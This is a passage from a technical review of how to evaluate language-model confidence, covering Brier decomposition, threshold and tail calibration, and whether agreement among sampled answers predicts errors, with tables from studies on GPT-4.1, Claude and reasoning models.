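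Richardson shows how much two scores can differ for the same forecasts. For heavy rain, which occurred about 2% of the time, a European ensemble had a Brier skill score of 0.06 and a ROC skill score of 0.65. The ROC skill score is AUROC rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. The ensemble's ROC skill score was close to the highest value any user could get from the forecasts, about 0.6, whereas its Brier skill score was an average that included many users who got no value from them. Richardson therefore recommends reporting both scores.

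### What recalibration can improve

Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Suppose a model uses *K* distinct confidence values. It gives the value *P_k* to *n_k* answers, of which a share *ō_k* are right, and its overall accuracy is *ō*. Then

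Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

- reliability = Σ (*n_k*/*N*)(*ō_k* − *P_k*)²
- resolution = Σ (*n_k*/*N*)(*ō_k* − *ō*)²
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better. Siegert shows that it equals how much the Brier score would improve if each stated confidence were replaced with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. Resolution is higher when accuracy varies more across confidence values. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

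In the earlier example, a model stated 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, but 92% of the answers with short traces were right, compared with 68% of those with long traces. The original confidence scores have zero reliability error, zero resolution and an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so their Brier score is 0.160. Changing the confidence to 92% for short traces and 68% for long traces raises resolution to 0.12² = 0.0144 and lowers the Brier score to 0.1456. The table compares the scores before and after this correction for two possible losses from a missed error.

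| Measure | 80% for every answer | 92% or 68% by trace length |
|---|---|---|
| ECE over all answers | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.1456 |
| Log score | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Expected cost, check 1 and error 4 | 800 | 660 |
| Expected cost, check 1 and error 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

ECE does not improve, because the original figures were already calibrated on average. The Brier score, log score and AUROC all improve, but whether the user benefits depends on the threshold. With a loss of 4, the threshold is 25%, so the user can check only the long traces and save 140. With a loss of 50, the threshold is 2%. Even the short traces have an 8% chance of error, so the user must check everything and the better figures save nothing.

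Zhu and Ebert explain in a forecast verification guide that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. The correction in the table improves resolution only because it uses trace length as well as the stated confidence.

### Calibration where the decision changes

One way to focus on decisions is to measure calibration over ranges of confidence that a threshold might separate. Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error for this purpose:

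Δ = sup over intervals *I* of |E[(*Y* − *f*) · 1{*f* ∈ *I*}]|.

Here *f* is the forecast probability and *Y* is the outcome. For each interval, the formula takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy and multiplies it by the share of answers in the interval. The score is the largest result, which is 0.04 for the 1,000 answers stated at 99%.

This number limits how much a user can lose by taking the confidence figures at face value instead of applying the best adjustment that never reverses the order of the answers. The extra loss per answer is at most 2Δ times the loss from an error. In the example, the limit is 2 × 0.04 × 50 = 4 per answer, and the actual extra loss is 1.5. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) seeks a measure with guarantees for any use of the figures, including adjustments that reverse the order.

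Rossellini and colleagues use an example to show why being close to a calibrated forecast is not enough. An event happens 75% of the time. A forecaster gives it a probability just below 75% whenever it will happen and just above 75% whenever it won't. Every forecast is almost identical to a calibrated forecast of 75%, but a user who acts when the forecast is 75% or higher makes the wrong decision every time.

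They also found a case in which Platt scaling, the two-number correction described earlier, leaves a cutoff error even with unlimited data. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls as confidence rises, has a limit on this error for a finite sample. A user who relies on a strict threshold therefore has a reason to test Platt scaling at that threshold before trusting it.

Weather services have a related concern with extreme events. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define tail calibration, which asks whether a forecast is reliable for outcomes beyond a high threshold. For a wind speed *Y*, a forecast distribution *F* and a fixed threshold *t*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, give two conditions:

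P(*Y* > *t*) = E[1 − *F*(*t*)] and P(*F_t*(*Y*) ≤ *u* | *Y* > *t*) = *u* for every *u* from 0 to 1.

The left-hand condition, on occurrence, requires storms to happen as often as forecast. If forecasts give a 2% chance of a storm on each of 1,000 days, about 20 storms should follow. The right-hand condition, on severity, requires the speeds of the storms that occur to match *F_t*, the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. A forecast that triples the real probability of every speed above the threshold satisfies the severity condition but predicts three times as many storms as occur.

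A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in the tail, where outcomes are extreme, and average scores may not reveal this. Allen and colleagues extend an earlier proof that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and show that combining several scores does not help. Wessel and colleagues found that three types of model for UK wind speeds all forecast extreme winds poorly. Training the models to forecast extreme winds better made their forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated.

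An answer scored only as right or wrong has no severity, so only the occurrence condition carries over directly. The nearest equivalent compares actual with expected errors among the most confident answers. The 1,000 answers at 99% confidence should contain 10 errors but contain 50, five times the expected number. If some errors do far more damage than others, the user would also need a forecast of the damage.

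Answers that can be wrong by different amounts allow a fuller test. The expected thresholded calibration error of Kurki and colleagues repeats the binned comparison at *K* thresholds, such as different amounts of rain, and averages the results:

ETCE = (1/*K*) Σ_k Σ_b *w_b* · |acc(*b*, *R_k*) − conf(*b*, *R_k*)|.

*R_k* is a threshold and *w_b* is the weight of a bin. Kurki and colleagues gave all 20 bins equal weight, because weighting by the number of forecasts would let dry weather dominate the score. The same approach would suit the age-at-death guesses in LifeEval, with the test's margins of error as thresholds. Equal weights keep common cases from outweighing rare ones, but they give sparse, noisy bins as much influence as bins with plenty of data.

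### Why looking only at failures is misleading

After an accident, people naturally ask whether the forecast gave enough warning. But if people judge forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

They showed this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. One forecaster made the best possible forecast each time, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it. The mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

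The same thing happens with language models. After the correction in the table, the 200 wrong answers have an average confidence of 73%. Someone who reviewed only these failures might conclude that the model is badly overconfident, although its figures are perfectly calibrated. A model that gave 50% to every answer would have a better Brier score on the failures (0.25 compared with 0.54) but a much worse one over all 1,000 answers (0.25 compared with 0.1456).

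In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, the analyst collects all answers with 90% to 95% confidence and counts how many were right. This comparison is fair because the user also sees the confidence before learning the outcome.

The "hallucination rate" on the AA-Omniscience benchmark has a similar weakness. The rate leaves out right answers, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The benchmark's net score avoids this by also giving credit for right answers.

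### How lucky guesses limit AUROC

On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are lucky guesses. A model's confidence cannot distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even an ideal confidence signal may fall well short of an AUROC of 1. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) calculates the highest possible AUROC for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random.

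Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *c* the chance of a lucky guess, which is 0.25 with four options. If the model knows a share *K* of the answers, then *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*, which gives

*K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Known answers make up *K*/*a* of the right answers, and an ideal signal ranks all of them above the wrong ones. Lucky guesses make up the remaining (1 − *K*)*c*/*a*, and the signal ranks them above wrong answers only half the time. The ceiling is therefore

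*K*/*a* + ½ · (1 − *K*)*c*/*a*.

Althoubi applied the formula to Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The model got 38.6% right, which implies that it could answer about 18% of the questions without guessing and that 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The highest achievable AUROC is therefore 0.735 rather than 1. Agreement among the model's samples had an AUROC of 0.605. Since chance is 0.5, agreement achieved 0.105 of the possible 0.235 improvement, or about 45%.

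In all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice test that Althoubi examined, the observed AUROC was below the ceiling by at least 0.094. The formula for the ceiling assumes random guessing. If a question draws a model towards a particular wrong option, the model will be right less often than chance, so fewer of its right answers are lucky and the real ceiling is higher. Comparisons of AUROC between multiple-choice and open-ended tests need to account for this ceiling, because a lower AUROC on multiple-choice questions may reflect the test format.

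### What to report

A report on confidence should give the actual error rate among answers just above and just below the decision threshold, along with the number of answers in each group. Strict thresholds require a lot of data. To be 95% sure that an error rate is below 2%, an analyst needs about 150 graded answers with no errors. If the real rate is 1%, a sample of 150 will contain at least one error 78% of the time, so the analyst will usually need more answers.

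Evaluators should also report calibration separately for short and long traces, and for high and low agreement. In the earlier example, this would show the opposite errors that cancel out in an overall ECE of zero. With three levels of trace length and three of agreement, there are nine groups, and testing a 2% threshold in each would require at least 1,350 graded answers in total.

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a user accepts fewer answers. For a threshold τ, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of answers with confidence of at least τ, and risk as the share of those answers that are wrong. A person handles the answers below τ. After the correction for trace length, risk is 20% at full coverage and 8% at half coverage. If every answer had 80% confidence instead, a user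 could only choose half of them at random, and the risk would stay at 20%.

Evaluations should report risk, the error rate among accepted answers, together with coverage, the share of questions answered. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 competition mathematics problems. At high confidence thresholds, more thinking sometimes lowered accuracy among the accepted answers, because the models answered more questions. The choice of score also affected the comparison between models. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the two improved similarly with more thinking. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, and the models answered only above 95% confidence, DeepSeek-R1-32B did substantially better than s1-32B at larger thinking budgets.

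Expected cost combines calibration, discrimination and the user's threshold in one number, but it depends on estimates of *C* and *L*, which may be little more than guesses. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* found that changing the assumed losses and prevention costs often changed which forecasts looked most valuable. Reporting the cost at several ratios of *C* to *L*, such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, would let readers use the one closest to their own. The analyst should calculate these costs on answers that were not used to choose the threshold. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that users may get less value than past performance suggests if conditions change or the sample used to set the threshold was too small.

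## Does disagreement among sampled answers predict error?

A model is more likely to be wrong when its sampled answers disagree, but the strength of this pattern varies widely between models and kinds of question. The pattern is fairly strong for reasoning models on mathematics and weak for models that repeat the same answer whether or not it is right. On hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Agreement can help a user rank answers, but the raw share of samples that agree is often a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

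### From majority votes to a measure of confidence

Researchers first used repeated sampling to improve accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples many chains of reasoning for one question and returns the most common final answer. They expected correct chains to reach the same answer by different routes, and mistaken chains to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

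Wang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy rose with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, and suggested using this share as an estimate of uncertainty. Token probabilities were less helpful, because the model gave its right and wrong reasoning chains similar probabilities.

Agreement is easy to count when answers are numbers or letters. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" look different but mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. A small language model checks each pair of answers, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The spread over the groups is the semantic entropy:

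SE(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) ln *p*(*c* | *x*),

where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of all answers to question *x* that have meaning *c*. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers, but only 0.33 once the first two are in one group.

Agreement uses only the size of the largest group of matching answers, while entropy uses the sizes of all the groups. If ten samples split six to four between two answers, agreement is 60% and entropy is 0.67. If six samples agree and the other four each give a different answer, agreement is still 60%, but entropy rises to 1.23.

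Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. With ten samples per question, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. A version that only counts the samples in each group of answers with the same meaning did about as well, so the method also works on closed models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

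The method targets errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might answer "KRAS G12C", which is right, in some samples and "KRAS G12D" in others. If a model has learned something false and repeats it every time, semantic entropy is low and the method misses the error. The method can also flag a correct answer as doubtful when it groups answers wrongly, as in one case where it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998".

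### When agreement equals the chance of being right

If a model's samples behaved like a large, reliable weather ensemble, answers given by 80% of them would be right 80% of the time.

Some language models come close to this standard. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Agreement was well calibrated when base models, which have learned only to predict text, answered in a word or a sentence. It was not reliably calibrated after instruction tuning, or when a model reasoned step by step before answering.

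One proposed explanation for calibrated agreement is based on how base models learn. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by giving the answer less often. Training should remove such an easily corrected error. But the model can make the correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. A model that has to work through a problem first often can't do this. Reasoning models write long chains of thought and get further training after the base stage, so the theory gives no reason to expect their agreement to be calibrated.

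Agreement can also understate the chance that an answer is right. If each person in a large crowd independently has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, about 70% will vote for the right answer each time, so the majority will almost always be right even though its share is only 70%. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* that, under conditions like these, vote shares become calibrated as the crowd grows only if its members' average accuracy approaches 100%. In the 39 sets of human labels they studied, majority vote shares were too low, with an average calibration error of about 12 points.

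Agreement among one model's sampled answers can understate or overstate how likely the most common answer is to be correct. It understates this when the model's errors are scattered across different answers and overstates it when the samples repeat the same errors.

### A large test on GPT-4.1

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests agreement as a confidence signal on 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course. Each member compared two models or two prompts on the same questions and took 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

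Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. A value of 0 means that agreement doesn't help predict which answers are right, and higher values mean that right answers tend to have higher agreement. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but it was only 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally higher on the AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, so samples from a model that can't solve a problem seldom coincide.

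The GPQA results show how far agreement was from the benchmark. The first three rows come from direct answers, and the last two compare prompts for the same model.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Rank correlation | Cases with agreement of 80% or more | Error rate in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
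| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 80% | 52% | 0.26 | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |

Average agreement exceeded accuracy by 21 to 41 points in every row, so the samples were underdispersed, like most raw weather ensembles. GPT-4.1, the biggest of the three models, had the largest gap. Its answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did on the same questions, but were slightly less accurate.

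GPT-4.1's majority answer was only slightly less likely to be wrong when agreement was high. Its error rate was 52% across all cases and 48% in cases with high agreement. For GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, the error rate fell from 48% to 36%.

Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%, partly because reasoning made the model more accurate overall. It is less certain that reasoning made agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rank correlation rose by 0.12, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.03 to 0.27.

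Many of the confident errors recurred across separate tests, so they were not due to chance in sampling. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement among the samples, while no more than 30% of the samples were right. A few questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make the model look worse than it is.

The study has several weaknesses. The runners wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or run dates. Ding therefore recorded the versions and repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 GPQA questions, with 20 samples per question. Average agreement was again 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, and both models got 48% right. The rank correlation was again lower for GPT-4.1, but the difference was too small to be reliable with so few questions.

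A 2026 study by Bahuguna reached similar conclusions about hard science questions. Majority voting made small models less accurate on most of them. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites both this study and Ding's audit.

### Agreement on a position, and between companies

Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. Ding sampled GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 50 times each on 48 questions, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer, whatever its letter, in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, although it was the right answer to a quarter of the questions in the original order.

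Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but these figures are imprecise because they come from only 48 questions. If a user repeats a multiple-choice question with the options in the same order, the answers may agree partly because the model tends to pick a certain position. Shuffling the options before each sample would make that tendency show up as disagreement.

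Ding put the 48 GPQA questions to three Claude models from Anthropic, sampling ten answers per question from each. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement among its samples, at 94%, but it was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. On questions where at least 80% of a model's samples agreed, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. These models may reason internally even when asked for a direct answer, so high agreement on wrong answers may not be limited to models that answer without reasoning. Asking models from different companies offers some protection against one model's errors, but the models may make the same mistakes.

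GPT-4.1 and Sonnet both answered 14 of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance alone would produce about five matches (38%). Claude Haiku 4.5 matched GPT-4.1's wrong answers at a similar rate, but the evidence for Opus was weaker. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors, however many models are on the panel.

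Shared and repeated errors also affect systems that use agreement to choose which model answers. Ding simulated a system that starts with a cheap model and passes questions with low agreement to a more expensive one. It got 30% to 36% of the GPQA questions right, depending on how many it passed on. GPT-4.1 mini alone got 40% right, and GPT-4.1 alone got 33%. Agreement identified harder questions, but the system sent them to a model that was no better at answering them.

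### Agreement in reasoning models

Ding's main study did not include models trained to reason. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. They took ten samples per question and repeatedly drew subsets of these to see how the signals improved with the number of samples.

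The table gives the AUROC of three signals: agreement, stated confidence averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer, and a combined score that averages the first two.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
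| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Agreement predicted error steadily better with more samples, but even with eight it was slightly worse on average than stated confidence. The combined score with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so it leaves many answers tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. For example, if two questions both have 100% agreement but stated confidence of 95% and 70%, averaging the two signals gives combined scores of 97.5% and 85%.

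The combination worked almost equally well for a wide range of weights, so users don't need to tune them carefully. Its advantage over stated confidence was largest in mathematics, where the two signals overlapped least. Some results differed from the averages. In law, agreement with eight samples had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. On GSM8K, one model's agreement reached only 0.597 with eight samples.

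In one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, agreement was a much weaker signal of correctness at high reasoning effort than at low effort for the same total number of tokens. One possible reason is that during a long chain of thought, the model already explores and rejects alternatives that would otherwise show up as disagreement between samples.

These results show how well agreement ranks answers, but not whether its value matches the chance of being right. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured calibration in 36 combinations of nine open reasoning models and five tasks. They took one answer and calculated the share of 100 further samples that matched it. On average, this share had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7 points on mathematics and 14.4 points on factual questions.

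Agreement was thus close to the benchmark on these mathematics tasks, unlike in Ding's study. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to reasoning training. Zollo and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters, asked mostly easier questions, and did not test on GPQA.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Taking 100 samples of every question is too expensive for most uses. Zollo and colleagues propose binary agreement calibration, which estimates how often samples agree by taking only two answers to each of many questions. It works in four steps:

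1. The analyst collects questions like those the model will face. Nobody has to grade the answers.
2. The model answers each question twice, and the analyst records 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.
3. The analyst gives the first answer a score, such as its average token probability, and fits a rising curve that predicts matches from scores.
4. For a new question, the model answers once, and the curve converts the answer's score into a confidence.

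A single match says little about one question, but the average over many questions is informative. If 100 answers have scores near 0.9 and the second answer matches in 72 cases, the corrected confidence for such answers is about 72%. In symbols, let *B* be the recorded match, *S* the real chance that another sample would match, and *U* the score. Each *B* has an average of *S*, so

E[*B* | *U*] = E[*S* | *U*].

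The score can also come from a small model trained to predict matches from the reasoning model's internal state. This version uses half the questions to train the small model and the other half to fit the curve. With 400 questions per task, it needs 800 answers in total. The table shows results averaged over the 36 combinations.

| Confidence estimate | Answers per new question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
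|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, corrected with pairs | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Trained score, corrected with pairs | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Trained score, corrected with graded answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Share of 100 samples that match | 101 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

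The researchers asked for stated confidence separately, so it required a second response. Using pairs of answers reduced the calibration error of token probabilities by almost two thirds but did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. The 100-sample estimate had a slightly higher ECE than the low-compute corrections, but a much higher AUROC and the best Brier score in the table. Sampling repeated answers to a question therefore adds information that a correction fitted on other questions can't fully replace. A version for closed models, in which a separate small model reads the question and answer, did about as well as the trained score in the table.

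The method learns how often answers match, which may differ from how often they are right. If *C* is the corrected confidence and *Z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

|E[*Z* | *C*] − *C*| ≤ |E[*S* | *C*] − *C*| + |E[*Z* − *S* | *C*]|.

The left side is the calibration error at confidence *C*. The first term on the right is the curve's error in predicting matches, which shrinks as the analyst adds questions. However, halving the guaranteed limit on the average error takes at least 64 times as many questions. The second term is the gap between how often answers match and how often they are right, and adding ungraded questions does not reduce it. For a model like GPT-4.1 on GPQA, most of a gap of about 40 points would remain in the corrected confidence. An analyst therefore needs some graded answers to tell whether the method is safe to use.

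### How many samples to take

Two samples combined with stated confidence are a good start for ranking answers. Del and colleagues found that adding six more samples raised the AUROC of the combined score by about 0.04 in mathematics and 0.02 elsewhere. Earlier work that didn't use stated confidence used more samples. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough for semantic entropy.

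Estimating agreement on a single question accurately takes many samples. If an answer has an 80% chance of appearing in each sample, its observed share is typically off by 18 percentage points with 5 samples, 13 with 10 and 4 with 100. Small samples also make agreement look too high, because which answer is most common depends partly on luck. If a model guesses at random among four options, the most common answer will make up an average of about 50% of 5 samples and 32% of 50, although each option has only a 25% chance.

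More samples don't always improve calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that most models that grade other models' answers were best calibrated at about ten runs, and that the models tended to become overconfident with more. For evaluating confidence methods, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that 100 samples per question gave stable Brier scores and that fewer were often enough.

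Agreement among samples is especially hard to use with strict safety thresholds. With ten samples, agreement can be 90% or 100% but nothing in between, so it can't represent a confidence of 98%. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an answer that appears in 95% of all possible samples will appear in all ten about 60% of the time.

Each sample costs more the longer the model thinks. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so eight samples could use 480,000 tokens on one question. At the Gemini 4 Neon price given earlier, two samples would cost about $13 and eight about $52. Grouping the answers by meaning adds little to the cost because the model that compares them is small.

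A user with many similar questions can save money by fitting a correction once. For 10,000 questions, sampling a second answer to each would require 10,000 extra answers, while binary agreement calibration needs 800 to fit the correction and none after that. A user can also stop sampling once the answers clearly agree. In Ding's simulation, this cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without making the majority answers less accurate. But stopping early leaves fewer samples for estimating confidence, so a correction should account for both the number of samples and how much they agree.

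## Why do samples sometimes agree on a wrong answer?

Samples agree on a wrong answer when a model makes the same mistake every time it runs. Repeated sampling shows how much the answers vary, but not how far they are from the truth. Turning on a model's thinking seems to make its wrong answers match more often. But when thinking is on, longer traces seem to make wrong answers vary more, so disagreement may be a better warning of error on long traces than on short ones.

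### Bias and variance

Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of predictions into squared bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance measures how far individual predictions fall from their average.

For a multiple-choice question, write each sampled answer *f* as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let *y* be the same kind of list for the right answer and *f̄* the average of the samples. Then

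E‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *f̄*‖² + E‖*f̄* − *f*‖².

The left side is the total error, and the terms on the right are squared bias and variance. The total error is a Brier score summed over all the options, so a wrong answer scores 2 instead of 1. The table shows two sets of ten samples for a question whose right answer is A.

| Sampled answers | Agreement | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance as share of error |
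|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once, B nine times | 90% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| A once, B, C and D three times each | 30% | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 40% |

The model is right one time in ten in both cases, so the total error is the same, but the user sees a sign of it only when the answers are scattered. Variance here is the chance that two answers picked at random from the set differ, so anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answer. Calculating squared bias requires the right answer, *y*. If all ten samples had been B, the variance would have been zero and the total error would have been 2, its maximum.

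Taking more samples does not reduce bias. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while squared bias stayed the same.

A second round of sampling can also produce the same wrong majority answer. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) used majority votes to choose between workflows, plans made up of several tool calls. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the same wrong workflow won the vote again in a separate run on 24 of 25 tasks. Many of these workflows had a valid structure but used the wrong tool or linked two steps incorrectly.

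### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model repeats it in every sample. They started with the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most likely next token. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at random and compared the meanings of all 16. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

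They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. Each test used the same right answers and the same number of errors, so the scores are comparable. The table gives the average AUROC over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions.

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
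| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same probe, plus one of a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, did slightly worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors. These errors have almost no spread, while some right answers vary a little, so the method often ranks a right answer as more doubtful than a wrong one. This result follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected errors without spread and then tested a measure of spread on them.

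In the other rows, every signal did worse on self-consistent errors, but asking the model whether its answer was true still worked better than chance. This may help explain why, in the tests on reasoning models described earlier, combining stated confidence with agreement ranked answers better than either signal alone.

Self-consistent errors may also make up a growing share of all errors as models improve. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this trend continues, checking whether samples agree will miss a larger share of the remaining errors, at least on factual questions like those tested.

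A second model can catch many of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding found far more overlap between models, but counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% figure also covers questions that Llama answered correctly. Ding's questions were also multiple-choice, which left few wrong options to choose from.

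Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training on example answers, but they did not establish the cause. A model may also commit to a mistaken approach early in its reasoning. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for signs of this by training simple classifiers to predict wrong answers from the token probabilities in either the start of a single trace or the whole of it.

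For some combinations of model and test, the start of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did, which Thoria and colleagues take as a sign of early commitment. For others, the whole trace predicted failure better, a pattern they call persistent uncertainty. One of these patterns appeared as predicted in 20 of 23 combinations. They expect disagreement among samples to reveal persistent uncertainty but not early commitment. However, early commitment makes samples agree on a wrong answer only if the model commits to the same mistake each time, and if it commits to a different mistake in each sample, its answers will disagree.

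The training method can even reverse the relationship between agreement and accuracy. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) took 16 samples per problem from models trained in different ways, using problems unlike those in training. As agreement rose above 60%, the accuracy of the majority answer climbed from 60% to 89% under one method but fell from 53% to 43% under another. A correction that raises confidence when agreement is high would make the second model's confidence less well calibrated.

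### Switching thinking on

Althoubi isolated the effect of thinking by using Qwen3, an open model family that can answer with thinking switched on or off, and keeping the weights, questions and sampling settings the same. Comparing reasoning models with other models would not isolate this effect, because they usually also differ in size and training data.

The study ran Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 1,171 problems from five tests. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics tests with open-ended answers. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge with ten options per question. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. The study collected 74,944 samples, including those from four other models used for comparison.

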